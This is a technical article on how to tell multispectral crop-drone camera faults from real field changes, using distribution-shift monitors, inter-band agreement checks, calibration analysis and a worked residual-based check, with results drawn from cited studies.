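Hodge and colleagues list sensor and software faults among the causes of covariate shift, alongside weather and use in new places. Their examples include a blurred camera, a worn mounting that vibrates, and a program that expects Celsius and receives Fahrenheit. A monitor that compares new data with the training data will respond to all of these faults, as it does to fog.

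However, a sensor fault often fits the definition of covariate shift poorly. When a fault lowers the near-infrared reading of a healthy canopy to 0.225, the combined readings may match those of sparse or sick plants in the training data. The correct label for those readings is now "healthy", so p(y|x) has changed as well as p(x).

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, measured how much the choice of response matters. In a flight simulator, an aircraft taxied along a runway while a model used camera images to estimate its distance and heading relative to the centreline. The team either added increasing noise to the images, to simulate a deteriorating camera, or switched to images from an airport absent from the training data. The right response was to replace the camera in the first case and to retrain the model, with extra weight on recent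 images, in the second. The "wrong response" column shows the error when the team swapped these remedies. The numbers are mean squared errors, and the error before either change was 0.17.

| Change | No response | Retraining with equal weights | Wrong response | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

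Replacing a working camera made almost no difference. Retraining on noisy images roughly halved the error but left it 2.4 times as large as with a new camera. A model retrained to suit a failing camera might also need retraining again after the repair.

If one of the crop drone's cameras is faulty, the team should repair it or, if the model can work without that camera's band, exclude the band. If the field is unfamiliar, the team should collect labelled data there, or stop using the model on such fields until it has done so. Software can also adapt to a fault during operation. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on a simulated walking robot. A small offset in one joint-angle reading stopped the robot from walking, but the adaptive controller recovered. It recovered only partly when the reading disappeared, probably because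 the other sensors could not supply all the missing information.

The distinction between a fault and a scene change is partly conventional. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* uses "fault" broadly, to include outside conditions that corrupt the output of a working sensor. A raindrop on the lens comes from the weather, but for practical purposes it is a fault because the crew has to wipe it off.

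### Agreement and familiarity

To tell these cases apart, it helps to check whether the bands agree with one another and whether each band's reading lies within the range of the training data. The two results are independent, which gives four combinations.

| | Every reading within the training range | Some readings outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Bands agree | Normal field | Unfamiliar crop with consistent bands |
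| Bands disagree | One band wrong, but at a common value | Flooding or snow, with every sensor working |

A normal field passes both checks, although the model may still misinterpret it.

An unfamiliar crop might have a denser, brighter canopy than any in the training data but keep the same relationship between bands. If two channels with a correlation of 0.95 both read 3.5 standard deviations above their means, the residual is only 0.56 times its normal standard deviation. The agreement check therefore passes, while a range check with a limit of three standard deviations raises an alarm. In this case the sensors are working correctly, and the model needs data on the new crop.

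The opposite happens when one band is wrong but its value is common. For example, the Prithvi study replaced satellite bands with their averages, and a range check would pass every one of those readings. Losing the red band this way did the most damage in every region tested. An agreement check has a good chance of detecting the fault, because a constant red value no longer varies with the other bands. The replayed sensor data that Kulinski and colleagues studied belong in the same cell of the table.

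Flooding and snow can set off both checks even when no sensor is faulty. Snow is bright in the visible bands, where a crop is dark, and water is dark in near-infrared. If the prediction function f_j was fitted only to soil and leaves, it will mispredict these surfaces. A camera whose fault produces extreme readings sets off both checks too. Flooding can also look like a fault that produces common readings, since shallow water between the rows may lower the near-infrared reading only to that of bare soil. Including some flooded and snowy plots in the fit would reduce these alarms but make the fitted relation looser.

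A designer needs two separate monitors to use the table. A single check against the joint distribution of all five bands, such as the Mahalanobis distance, can raise an alarm in three of the four cells and does not show which of the three applies.

### Shifts that an agreement check misses

An agreement check will usually miss an unfamiliar crop if its bands are consistent. It will usually miss a label shift too, because a field with more blight than usual consists of plots that each look familiar. No test that uses only the readings, including this one, can detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of the readings has not changed. To detect one, someone has to visit the field and compare the map with the plants.

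Images can also be taken at the wrong time even though every band is working correctly. The Prithvi model identifies crops from satellite images taken on three dates. At eight sites, the team compared its results for dates in the growing season with results for dates outside it. At Kearney, Nebraska, accuracy fell from 84% to 36%, but average confidence fell only from 85% to 76%. In just over half of the scene, the model was wrong with at least 50% confidence. Performance fell much less for water, forest and buildings than for crops, which the model tells apart by how they change over the season. An agreement check trained on bare soil as well as leaves would not be expected to raise an alarm.

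Monte Carlo dropout gave a higher uncertainty for the off-season dates at all eight sites, even where ordinary confidence was still well calibrated. The team ran the model 20 times on each image, switching off random parts of its final stage each time, and measured how uncertain the combined answer was. This method complements an agreement check because it responds to images unlike those the model was trained on, while an agreement check tests whether the bands fit together.

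### Tools that check the training range

Existing software can check whether new images resemble a model's training data. In November 2026, Almansour and Tonguz compared three open-source libraries for this in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained models to classify aerial scenes from one image collection, then tested them on two others with matching classes. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one collection and from 97.5% to 88.2% on the other. They examined whether the libraries could detect the shift between collections from the values just before the model's last layer or from the model's outputs.

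PyTorch-OOD scores each image separately. Its six methods were fast, taking 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image, but they separated familiar from shifted images poorly. They scored 0.71 to 0.77 in the harder test, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance scored highest but took the longest. When the threshold was set so that a method classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 83% to 88% of the other.

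Alibi-Detect and NannyML compare a batch of images with the training data. Almansour and Tonguz used batches of 16, 32 and 64 images, and detection generally improved with batch size. Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, which compares cumulative distributions, had a high detection rate even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, needed larger batches. The detection rate covers only shifted batches, so it does not measure how often a test raises a false alarm on familiar ones.

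The libraries also differed in speed. The same Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another comparison of cumulative distributions, ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML. Both versions ran on the central processor, while two other Alibi-Detect tests used a graphics processor and were faster. These timings exclude image collection. If a drone takes one photograph every two seconds, a batch of 64 takes more than two minutes to collect, far longer than the calculation. That delay is acceptable if a crew examines the map after landing, but it is too long for an aircraft avoiding obstacles.

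The image collections differed in several ways at once, including location and how the images were taken. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that their test does not isolate any one kind of shift. The test therefore shows how well the tools detect unfamiliar images, but not whether they can tell a new sensor from a new landscape.

*Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for farm machinery that estimates whether a camera image is good enough for the machine's perception system, based on the distribution of the system's training data. If the estimate falls below a minimum, the monitor classifies the image as unsafe for highly automated work. On 1,592 test images (clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or over-exposed), it was between 97.6% and 98.9% accurate.

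That is much better than the single-image results for aerial scenes, probably because dirt and fog alter an image more visibly than a change of image collection does. MIRMI's *ICRA 2025* (2025), an interview from a robotics institute in Munich, mentions that the team had difficulty generating realistic low-quality images, so accuracy on a working tractor could differ. The monitor also groups together causes that need different responses, since a driver can clean a dirty lens but has to wait for fog to clear. On a multispectral camera, an agreement check could help tell these causes apart, because dirt on one of the five lenses disturbs one band, while fog affects all of them.

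### Four tests for the cause

After an alarm, the photographs often contain evidence of its cause. Successive photographs usually overlap heavily so that the software can join them. With 75% overlap, the drone advances a quarter of a frame between photographs, so each plant appears in four of them, at a different position each time. A dark patch on the ground therefore moves across the frame, while a patch caused by dust or dead pixels stays in place. The crew should check the separate photographs, because the finished map blends them.

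This test fails when a camera loses sensitivity evenly across the image, since there is no patch to follow. It can also flag a working camera as faulty, because the drone's shadow and the sun's glint on water move with the drone. Han and colleagues similarly used motion to separate causes, turning a simulated spacecraft to make mild faults easier to distinguish.

Which bands have changed also helps distinguish a fault from a real change. A camera fault usually affects one band, while changes in plants tend to affect several in physically plausible combinations. A canopy that is dying back reflects more red and less near-infrared. If only near-infrared has dropped and the other four bands still match a dense, healthy canopy, a fault is more likely. But the light sensor serves all five bands, so an error there can look like a change in the whole scene. Real changes can also be confined to one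 part of the spectrum, as with the wheat infection that was visible in red-edge data but not in maps of the usual indices.

The timing of the change is another clue. A filter that cracks in flight affects every photograph from then on, whereas crops usually change over days. The crew can plot the residuals in the order the photographs were taken and look for a step. Slow faults leave no step, however. Bartels (2024), writing about sensors that monitor the condition of structures, warns that ageing systems deteriorate gradually and keep producing plausible but wrong data. The field can also cause a step, for example when the drone crosses the edge of a flooded patch. If the residual returns to normal when the drone flies back over dry ground, the step came from the field.

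The most direct test is to measure something whose reflectance is known, such as the calibration panel. If the panel's near-infrared reading has changed since take-off, but the light and the panel's readings in the other bands have not, the camera is almost certainly at fault. But a fault that appears only when the camera is hot may disappear before the crew repeats the measurement, and the panel may have become dusty or wet.

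If a reference is wrongly assumed to be fixed, a change in it can be blamed on a working sensor. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a spacecraft-docking experiment in which a small robot floats almost without friction on a granite table and steers towards a printed target. After each run, the researchers stuck another white strip on the target to imitate paint chipping off over many dockings. Their monitor raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed to reach its position at run 30, although the camera was working throughout.

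These tests fail for different reasons, so two that agree are much stronger evidence than one. Faults and scene changes can also occur together, and then the results may conflict. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a report on a robot-perception competition, states that shifts in practice often occur in combination and lists a change of viewpoint during sensor degradation as an open problem.

### Several monitors and the order of their alarms

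The docking experiment tested a general monitor for gradual change, which Hindy and colleagues later extended to diagnose the cause. The monitor trains a small neural network to pick the more recent of two images, one from the latest run and one from earlier runs not used in training. If nothing has changed, no network can do better than chance in the long run, so if the network keeps doing better, the images must differ systematically. The monitor retrains the network after each run, so it can learn to recognise changes that nobody expected.

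The monitor combines the guesses into one number. After n runs with S correct guesses, its value is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

M starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. If both are equally likely, the expected next value equals the present value, which makes M a martingale. By Doob's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 100 by chance is at most 1%. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore limits the false-alarm probability to 1% for the whole period of use, however long. With an ordinary residual threshold, that probability grows as the test is repeated.

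Under this formula, M needs at least 13 runs to pass 100, even if every guess is correct. M tends to shrink unless the network is right more than about 62% of the time, so the monitor may never detect a subtle change.

Luo and colleagues tested the monitor on the simulated taxiing aircraft, using one image from each run because images from the same run are too alike to count as separate evidence. When daylight gave way to evening, the alarm came after an average of 14.5 runs. An older martingale method took 161 and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. When they tilted the camera slightly, as if something had knocked it, the alarm came after 21.8 runs. The monitor raised two false alarms in 300 trials with no change, or 0.67%.

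An image monitor responds the same way to dusk and to a tilted camera, so it cannot identify the cause. Hindy and colleagues therefore added a second monitor that checks the model's outputs, which are the aircraft's estimated distance and heading relative to the runway centreline. They reasoned that a worn camera makes the images grainier without changing how the aircraft actually moves, while a new airport with a wider runway changes both the images and the path. Whichever monitor raises an alarm first indicates the cause.

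They also trained a third monitor on features that respond strongly to image brightness. The table shows the average number of runs before each alarm and how often the monitor intended for the change responded first.

| Change | Image monitor | Output monitor | Brightness monitor | Intended monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 15.5 | 26.2 | No alarm | 100% |
| New airport | 22.7 | 16.4 | No alarm | 100% |
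| Darker images | 23.0 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 89% |

The image and output monitors eventually responded to all three changes. For example, noise makes the model's estimates worse, which makes the outputs look unusual too. The diagnosis therefore depends on which alarm comes first, and the first alarm led by only about 5 to 11 runs. On the floating robot, the correct monitor for each change responded to added noise after 23.5 runs and to a new starting position after 18.2, while the older method took 31.9 and 58.3.

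Hindy and colleagues then simulated 1,000 runs with a change about every 100 runs, and compared targeted responses with scheduled maintenance that applied every remedy. There were an average of 5.6 crashes with maintenance every 100 runs, 3.8 with maintenance every 50 runs, and none with the targeted responses. Maintenance every 50 runs gave the lower average error (0.248 against 0.281), but a change that began just after maintenance could still cause a crash before the next round.

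The trials leave some doubt about whether the results apply to real faults, because the camera degradation was artificial noise that grew steadily and no trial combined a fault with a new environment. Hindy and colleagues also acknowledge that the changes they tested do not fit neatly into the definitions of covariate, label and concept shift.

The reasoning behind the output monitor is weaker on a crop drone. A near-infrared camera that loses half its sensitivity can alter the stress map on the next flight, and so can an outbreak of disease, so the order of the two alarms might reveal little about the cause. A more promising design would add a monitor for the residuals between bands, which, like the brightness monitor, would check for one particular change. It would respond to a faulty band and probably not to an ordinary outbreak of a familiar disease, though flooding could still trigger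 it. If each of the three monitors has a false-alarm limit of 1%, their combined limit is 3%.

The greater difficulty is time, because a whole flight counts as one run and 13 weekly flights take three months. Luo and colleagues suggest that a fleet can collect runs faster because each robot contributes its own. Thirteen drones could therefore show in a day that the crop has changed across a region, but not that one drone's camera is faulty, because the other twelve would be sending normal images.

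## A worked check for a multispectral crop camera

One flight over one field yields thousands of residuals between bands, so a check on them does not have to wait for thirteen flights. Searches found no published monitor that compares the bands of a multispectral crop camera in this way. The closest practice they found is in *BAWSeg* (2026), a survey of weeds in barley. Its crew monitored shutter speed, saturation, the light sensor and the camera mount, and repeated any pass that failed, but none of these tests compares one band with another. The design below, which nobody has flown, therefore combines the methods and measurements cited.

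### The camera and its calibration

EagleNXT's *RedEdge-P* describes a camera with five multispectral lenses and a sixth, panchromatic lens, which records a broad range of wavelengths in finer detail. AgEagle's *Meet the RedEdge-P*, an older specification of the same camera, lists 1.6 megapixels for each multispectral band and the same band centres as the first table. All the lenses can record at the same moment, which helps the check because a gust of wind or a passing cloud between exposures would make the bands disagree even if every sensor worked properly.

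The kit includes a light sensor and a calibration panel. The light sensor measures incoming light in each of the five bands, so a fault in it may scale one band or all of them.

Software turns a raw pixel value into reflectance in two steps. The first gives radiance, the amount of light arriving from that spot, and according to MicaSense, the brand behind the camera, it corrects for black level, sensitivity, gain, exposure and the darkening towards the edges of the lens. The second step multiplies the radiance by a factor that comes from a photograph of the panel:

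F_i = ρ_i / L_i

Here ρ_i is the panel's known reflectance in band i, and L_i is its average radiance in the photograph. MicaSense calculates the factor separately for each band, so one bad panel photograph can produce a fault in a single band. If stray light makes the panel look 25% too bright in near-infrared, the factor is 1/1.25, or 0.8, of its correct value, and every near-infrared reflectance from that flight is 20% too low. If the panel photograph is saturated, the recorded radiance is too low, so the factor and the reflectances are too high.

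Processing software can distort the comparison too. Some crews use the panchromatic image to sharpen the other bands, which mixes readings from one lens into all of them, so the check should run on the unsharpened bands. Software can also confuse the bands. MicaSense warns that the camera's files put near-infrared before red edge, and that images prepared with its own processing library keep that order. A mapping program that labels the bands in order of wavelength will swap the two. The healthy canopy in the first table would then appear to have a near-infrared reflectance of 0.25 and a red-edge reflectance of 0.45, and its NDVI would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. Both reflectances are common in a field, but no green canopy has a higher reflectance in red edge than in near-infrared, so the residuals would be very large. A program can avoid the mistake by reading the band's name and central wavelength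 from each image's metadata.

### Why leaves and soil need different relations

Chlorophyll absorbs green light less strongly than blue and red, and it absorbs hardly any near-infrared. Near-infrared light scatters at the boundaries between cells and air spaces inside the leaf, so much of it comes back out. The red-edge band lies where reflectance rises steeply between red and near-infrared. The raw images of potted wheat in *Exploring the Application of UAV-Multispectral Sensors for Proximal Imaging of Agricultural Crops* (Kondraju, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) show this pattern. The near-infrared image is the brightest, followed by red edge and green, while red and blue are dark.

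The bands are related because they all respond to the same leaves. As a crop grows over bare ground, red reflectance falls and near-infrared rises. Once the canopy has closed, red changes little, but near-infrared keeps rising for a while because light that passes through the top leaves can reflect off the leaves below. Red is then a poor predictor of near-infrared, so the check has to rely more on the red edge.

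Soil has no chlorophyll. Its reflectance usually rises gently from blue to near-infrared, and rain darkens all the bands together. Across patches of bare soil, therefore, a higher red reading goes with a higher near-infrared reading, the reverse of the pattern in a crop. Suppose that two fits to earlier flights gave

canopy: near-infrared = 0.54 − 1.75 × red

soil: near-infrared = 0.06 + 1.2 × red

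where the canopy line holds for red values from about 0.08 to 0.13. These invented lines use only one predictor to keep the arithmetic short, while a real check would use all four other bands. At a red reflectance of 0.12, the prediction is 0.33 for canopy and 0.20 for soil. A single line fitted to both would be wrong for each of them, and its residuals would be too widely spread to reveal a moderate fault.

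A test flight in Colorado shows the difference in real data. *Field Validation of UAS-Mounted Multispectral Cameras Against High-Fidelity Airborne Spectrometry* (2026) reports these average reflectances from a RedEdge-M, an older camera in the same series:

| Band | Vegetation | Gravel road |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.074 | 0.119 |
| Green | 0.091 | 0.145 |
| Red | 0.103 | 0.176 |
| Red edge | 0.149 | 0.186 |
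| Near-infrared | 0.207 | 0.207 |

The near-infrared readings are identical, so only the other bands distinguish plants from gravel. The vegetation reflected more red than green because it had not yet leafed out. For its red reflectance of 0.103, the canopy line above would predict a near-infrared reflectance of 0.36, far above the actual 0.207. A check fitted only to a mature crop would therefore raise a false alarm over young or dormant plants, so the sound flights should include early growth.

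### How large the errors of real cameras are

The camera's ordinary errors limit how small a fault the check can detect. Shrestha, Scholl and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Radiometric Calibration Evaluation of Uncrewed Aerial System (UAS) Headwall and MicaSense*, tested a RedEdge-MX Dual, which combines two five-band cameras. They flew it at 62 metres over a vegetated US Geological Survey field in South Dakota while colleagues measured the same ground on foot with a spectrometer. After the maker's standard processing, the camera's readings were within 0.005 of the spectrometer's in the bands below 700 nanometres and within 0.015 in those above. The published results come from a single day, because cloud and wildfire smoke spoiled the other three.

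The camera did much worse on bright surfaces. On a panel with a true reflectance of about 0.55, it gave 0.35 in the four shortest-wavelength bands and 0.47 in the others. The automatic exposure suited vegetation, so bright targets saturated the sensor. On the brightest ones, every pixel had the same maximum value. The bands disagreed by 0.12 on a surface that reflects about equally in all of them, even though nothing was broken. Pale dry soil, a road or plastic sheeting could set off a false alarm in the same way. Later correction can't recover the data lost in saturated pixels, according to MicaSense's *The Importance of Radiometric Calibration*. One remedy is a fixed exposure, which *Selection of appropriate multispectral camera exposure settings and radiometric calibration methods* (2024) found to give more accurate readings across space and time than automatic exposure in tests of a RedEdge-3.

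Shrestha and colleagues also tried the empirical line method. The crew lays out a dark and a bright panel of known reflectance, photographs them from the air and fits a straight line for each band to convert the camera's readings to reflectance. This reduced the errors over vegetation to within 0.005 in all bands. Adding more panels did not improve the results further for the study's second camera, a Headwall instrument that records hundreds of narrow bands.

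The method depends on correct panel reflectances. Headwall supplied reference tarps with listed reflectances in 2021, and by 2023 the two brighter tarps measured about 0.05 higher than listed across most of the spectrum. The gap was smaller at short wavelengths, so calibrating with the listed values distorted the relation between bands as well as the overall brightness. A new set of panel values can therefore cause a sudden disagreement even when every camera is working correctly.

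The RedEdge-M in Colorado had a different pattern of error. In near-infrared, it measured reflectances of 0.434 on a bright tarp and 0.076 on a dark one, while a field spectrometer measured 0.505 and 0.027, respectively. Across the flight area, a straight-line fit of the camera's near-infrared readings against those of an airborne spectrometer had a slope of 0.74 and an intercept of 0.051. By that fit, the camera would read about 0.38 for a canopy with a true reflectance of 0.45. Its NDVI was also low, by a median of 0.027.

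An agreement check fitted to flights that already had this error would treat it as normal and could detect only a later change in it. A grower who takes a stress threshold from a study that used another camera still needs an accurate calibration, because the bands can keep their usual relation while the NDVI is consistently too low.

Processing software also affects the measured reflectance. *Identifying the Optimal Radiometric Calibration Method for UAV-Based Multispectral Imaging* (Daniels, Eeckhout and colleagues, 2023) compared five calibration methods on a sunny and an overcast flight. The most accurate used several grey panels photographed from flight height, although the differences between most methods were small. Two commercial packages, Pix4D Fields and Agisoft Metashape, produced different reflectances from the same raw images. Metashape had the larger bias in every band except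 705 nanometres, where Pix4D Fields did. A relation fitted to maps from one package may therefore not hold for maps from the other, and a software update can also invalidate it.

With the light sensor's correction switched off, Daniels and colleagues got better results from three of their methods under an overcast sky, and Shrestha and colleagues got better results on their one good day. According to Daniels and colleagues, the sensor is highly sensitive to its angle to the sun, which changes whenever the drone tilts.

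### A light leak that calibration missed

A camera can pass its calibration and still be wrong over plants. *First Field Validation of a New VNIR–SWIR-Based Six-Band Multi-Camera System* (Jenal, Reddig and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone system built to measure water and protein in wheat. It has six cameras, with filters at 910, 980, 1,100, 1,200, 1,510 and 1,650 nanometres. The team calibrated it in the air with five grey panels, and the straight-line fit was nearly perfect for every band (R² above 0.999).

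They had also laid out a second set of panels, made of a different material and not used in the calibration. In five bands, the camera's readings closely matched the true reflectance of these panels. In the 910-nanometre band, the slope between the two was 0.68 instead of 1. When they compared that band with a field spectrometer over 36 wheat plots, the slope was only 0.44 and the average error was about 33%.

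A laboratory test showed that the cause was the filter, which let through light from about 1,196 nanometres upwards as well as the intended light near 907 nanometres. Manufacturers design such filters for silicon sensors, which do not respond to wavelengths that long. This camera's sensors respond up to 1,700 nanometres, so they recorded the leaked light as if it belonged to the 907-nanometre band.

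The grey panels hid the leak because they reflect much the same share of light at all these wavelengths. Suppose that a share w of the calibrated signal comes from the intended band and the rest from the leak:

reading = w × ρ_910 + (1 − w) × ρ_leak

If a panel has the same reflectance at 910 nanometres and at the leaking wavelengths, the reading is correct whatever the value of w. Wheat reflects less at the leaking wavelengths because water in its leaves absorbs much of the longer-wavelength light. With invented values of w = 0.5 and a reflectance of 0.45 at 910 nanometres and 0.15 at the leaking wavelengths, the reading would be 0.30, a third too low. The second panel set probably exposed the problem because its coating reflected the longer wavelengths differently.

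Jenal and colleagues found the fault by comparing bands with outside references rather than with each other. A relation fitted to flights with this filter would have included the effect of the leak. A relation derived from spectrometer measurements of wheat might have revealed it, because green leaves reflect similar amounts at 910 and 980 nanometres, so a reading a third too low would have stood out. An ordinary crop camera with silicon sensors should not have this leak, but a relation fitted to its flights could also include the effect of any fault already present. Before using a set of flights as the standard for sound behaviour, the developer should check each band against a spectrometer or panels not used to calibrate it.

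### The check in order

The images from the five bands must be aligned first, so that all five readings for a piece of ground come from the same place. Kondraju and colleagues aligned images from a RedEdge-MX by finding distinctive points in each band, matching them and warping the images until the matches coincided. This worked for a plant photographed from the side, but in images taken from above, leaves far from the centre stayed misaligned, at first because most of the matched points lay on or near the calibration panel. Adding points on the pot and its surroundings improved the alignment, but some misalignment remained.

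Their camera was only about a metre and a half from the plants, and distance removes most of this problem. If two lenses are a distance b apart at height H, and the software aligns their images at ground level, a leaf at height h appears displaced between the two images by

b × h / (H − h)

If two lenses are 3 centimetres apart and the camera is 1.5 metres above the ground, a leaf at a height of half a metre appears to shift by 1.5 centimetres between their images. From 60 metres, a leaf at a height of one metre shifts by about half a millimetre, far less than the 4 centimetres that one pixel covers. The remaining errors on a survey flight come mainly from lens distortion, poor matching and leaves moving in the wind.

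Misalignment between the red and near-infrared images produces false residuals at the edges of crop rows. In the earlier example, bare soil had a reflectance of 0.20 in red and 0.30 in near-infrared, and full canopy had 0.05 and 0.45. If the near-infrared image is shifted by one pixel, an edge pixel can combine the red reflectance of a leaf (0.05) with the near-infrared reflectance of soil (0.30), which gives a residual of about −0.15. The error has the opposite sign at the other edge of the row, so averaging over a larger area cancels most of it.

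The software then converts the aligned images to reflectance. This conversion should use the same software package, settings and panel values as the flights used for the fit, with the light-sensor correction either on for all flights or off for all. If the crew photographs the panel again after the flight, the software can also compare the two sets of factors F_i. If only the sun's brightness has changed, all five factors should have changed by about the same percentage.

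Next, the software divides the map into tiles 2 metres square. Each tile contains about 2,500 pixels, each 4 centimetres across, which is enough to average out noise and most edge errors. A one-pixel shift replaces one of the tile's fifty columns of pixels. Even if that column changed from canopy to soil, the tile's near-infrared average would change by only 0.003. A five-pixel shift could change it by 0.015, so alignment still matters.

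Some tiles should be left out, commonly because of shadow. Ground shaded by a hedge or a cloud receives mainly skylight, which is rich in blue and poor in near-infrared. The calibration assumes full sunlight, so shaded plants look too dark, more so in near-infrared than in blue. The light sensor cannot correct for a small cloud that shades the crop but not the drone, according to MicaSense's *Why Use Panels with a Light Sensor?* In a related finding, *Optimizing Data Consistency in UAV Multispectral Imaging for Radiometric Correction* (2025) reports that two makes of camera on one drone agreed closely over vegetation in matching bands, but their readings were often negatively correlated over shadow, bare soil and artificial surfaces.

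Viewing angle is another source of false disagreement. A camera with the sun behind it records mostly sunlit leaves, while one facing the sun records more shade. Near-infrared light scatters from leaf to leaf and partly lights the shaded leaves, but leaves absorb most of the red, so the two bands change by different proportions. In the middle of a map, the software can use pixels seen from almost directly above. At the edges, where fewer photographs overlap, it has to use slanted views. The RedEdge-M maps from Colorado had visible errors there in every band. The remedy is to fly a slightly larger area than necessary and discard the margin.

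A tilted camera has the same effect anywhere on the map. During one of the South Dakota flights, the Headwall camera's mount let it roll to about 20 degrees for most of the second part, and its reflectances were badly off. When Shrestha and colleagues used only images from nearly overhead, the reflectances at most wavelengths were again within 0.005 of the spectrometer's. The software can read the camera's angle from the flight log and skip tilted images.

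The rules for leaving tiles out should not depend on the band under test. Software often finds shadow by looking for dark pixels in near-infrared, but if the near-infrared camera loses sensitivity, that rule will discard the tiles that would reveal the fault. The software should also count the tiles it leaves out and, if less than half of the field remains, record the flight as unchecked instead of passed.

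The remaining tiles need a land-cover class so that the software can apply the right relation. *Optimizing Data Consistency* separates vegetation from other surfaces at an NDVI of 0.2. This is simple but has a similar weakness, because a faulty reading can change the class. A sparse tile with red at 0.12 and near-infrared at 0.20 has an NDVI of 0.25, so it counts as vegetation. If the near-infrared reading is 20% low, the NDVI falls to 0.14 and the tile counts as soil. The soil line above then predicts a near-infrared value of 0.20, which leaves a residual of only −0.04. A fit for sparse crops might have given a larger one. It is safer to take the class from the last sound flight or from a map of what the farmer planted, and to update it as the crop grows.

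The developer uses the sound flights to fit each band to the other four, separately for each class. With three classes (canopy, soil and partly covered ground) and five bands, this gives fifteen fits. Each fit has its own residual spread σ_j, measured on whole flights left out of the fit. The software can then calculate five residuals for each tile of a new flight and divide each by its spread.

For each band, the software takes the median residual over all the canopy tiles. A few flooded or badly aligned tiles barely change the median, but a camera fault shifts it because the fault affects every tile. The developer measures how much this median varies between sound flights. Suppose the near-infrared residual has a spread of 0.02 in a single tile, and its median has a spread of 0.006 between flights. A 5% loss of sensitivity lowers a reading of 0.40 by 0.02. This drop is too small to detect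 in a single tile, where it equals the normal spread, but it is more than three times the spread of the median.

The way the residuals vary across the field also indicates the type of fault. With a gain fault of 20%, a tile that should read 0.30 reads 0.06 too low, and one that should read 0.50 reads 0.10 too low. With a constant bias, both readings are off by the same amount. Plotting the residuals against the predictions distinguishes the two faults.

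In the last step, the software logs the result or raises an alarm. A sensible rule is to log any tile whose residual exceeds 3.29σ_j, with its position, and to raise an alarm when the median for the whole flight is outside its normal range. Large residuals confined to one corner of the field are more likely to come from the ground than from the camera, so the software should log them with a note to inspect that corner. It should also log the medians after every flight, because a slow drift may show up over a season before any one flight reaches the alarm threshold.

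### A faulty reading and a stressed crop

This example is illustrative. The model marks a tile as stressed when its NDVI is below 0.65, and near-infrared reflectance across the field ranges from 0.25 to 0.55. Predictions come from the canopy line, with a residual spread of 0.02.

| | Healthy tile, camera sound | Healthy tile, near-infrared 20% low | Stressed tile, camera sound |
|---|---|---|---|
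| Red | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Near-infrared reading | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Near-infrared prediction | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Residual | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Residual in spreads | 0 | −4.0 | −0.5 |
| NDVI | 0.667 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Marked as stressed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Residual beyond 3.29 spreads | No | Yes | No |

The faulty near-infrared reading from the healthy tile and the reading from the stressed tile are both 0.32, an ordinary value for this field, so a range check would pass both. The model marks both tiles as stressed. Only the red reading distinguishes the two tiles. Stressed plants with less chlorophyll and fewer leaves reflect more red, and the canopy line predicts a near-infrared reflectance within half a spread of 0.32 for such plants. In the healthy tile, the red reading is still that of a dense green crop, which should reflect about 0.40 in near-infrared.

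The spread of 0.02 is an assumption, but a realistic one. The five sound bands of the camera built by Jenal and colleagues had typical errors of between 0.010 and 0.023 over wheat plots. Those errors were measured against a spectrometer, so a crop team would have to measure the spread of its own residuals between bands. If the spread were 0.04, the faulty tile would be only two spreads from its prediction and would not be logged.

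If the residuals are normally distributed, a residual of four spreads occurs by chance in about one sound tile in 16,000, so one such residual on a map of 10,000 tiles is weak evidence of a fault. But a damaged camera or a bad panel factor affects all the tiles. If most canopy tiles have readings near 0.40, the median residual will be close to −0.08, about 13 times its spread between flights, and the software will raise an alarm.

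From these two readings alone, the faulty band could be red rather than near-infrared. A near-infrared reflectance of 0.32 would be normal if the true red value were about 0.126, which would mean the red camera was reading 36% too low. The check can identify the faulty band by leaving out each of the two in turn and comparing the other with blue, green and red edge.

Stress and a fault can also occur together. If the near-infrared camera reads 20% low over the stressed tile, the reading is 0.256 and the residual is −0.074, or 3.7 spreads. The tile goes into the log even though its map label is correct. The grower would still want to know about the fault, because the NDVI of 0.36 makes the stress look more severe than it is.

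The check can miss stress that breaks the usual relation in the other direction, and mistake it for a fault. Some diseases damage the inside of the leaf, which lowers near-infrared, before the leaf loses much chlorophyll. A newly infected patch could then have normal red and low near-infrared, just like the faulty tile. For such a patch, the log entry would be the useful result, provided someone goes to look.

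### From the map to the sprayer

EagleNXT advertises the camera for deciding if, when and where a crop needs another application of fertilizer, and *A UAV-Based Multispectral and RGB Dataset for Multi-Stage Paddy Crop Monitoring* likewise recommends vegetation indices as a basis for management decisions. A wrong reading can thus lead directly to a wrong treatment. The number of tiles affected follows from the formula for NDVI, which depends only on the ratio q of near-infrared to red:

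NDVI = (q − 1) / (q + 1)

An NDVI of 0.65 corresponds to a ratio q of 4.71. When near-infrared reads 20% low, the measured ratio is 0.8q, so the model marks as stressed every tile whose true ratio is below 4.71/0.8, or 5.89, which corresponds to a true NDVI of 0.71. The map therefore shows all the healthy tiles with a true NDVI between 0.65 and 0.71 as stressed.

The harm this does depends on how many tiles lie in that interval. On a 4-hectare map divided into 10,000 tiles of 4 square metres, 1,500 such tiles would cover 0.6 hectares. If the farmer's software converts the map into instructions for a sprayer, that area receives a fungicide it does not need. If the map controls irrigation, plants with enough water get more, which can wash nitrogen out of the soil. A grower who walked to the marked tiles would find healthy plants, but one who sends the map straight to the machine skips that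 step.

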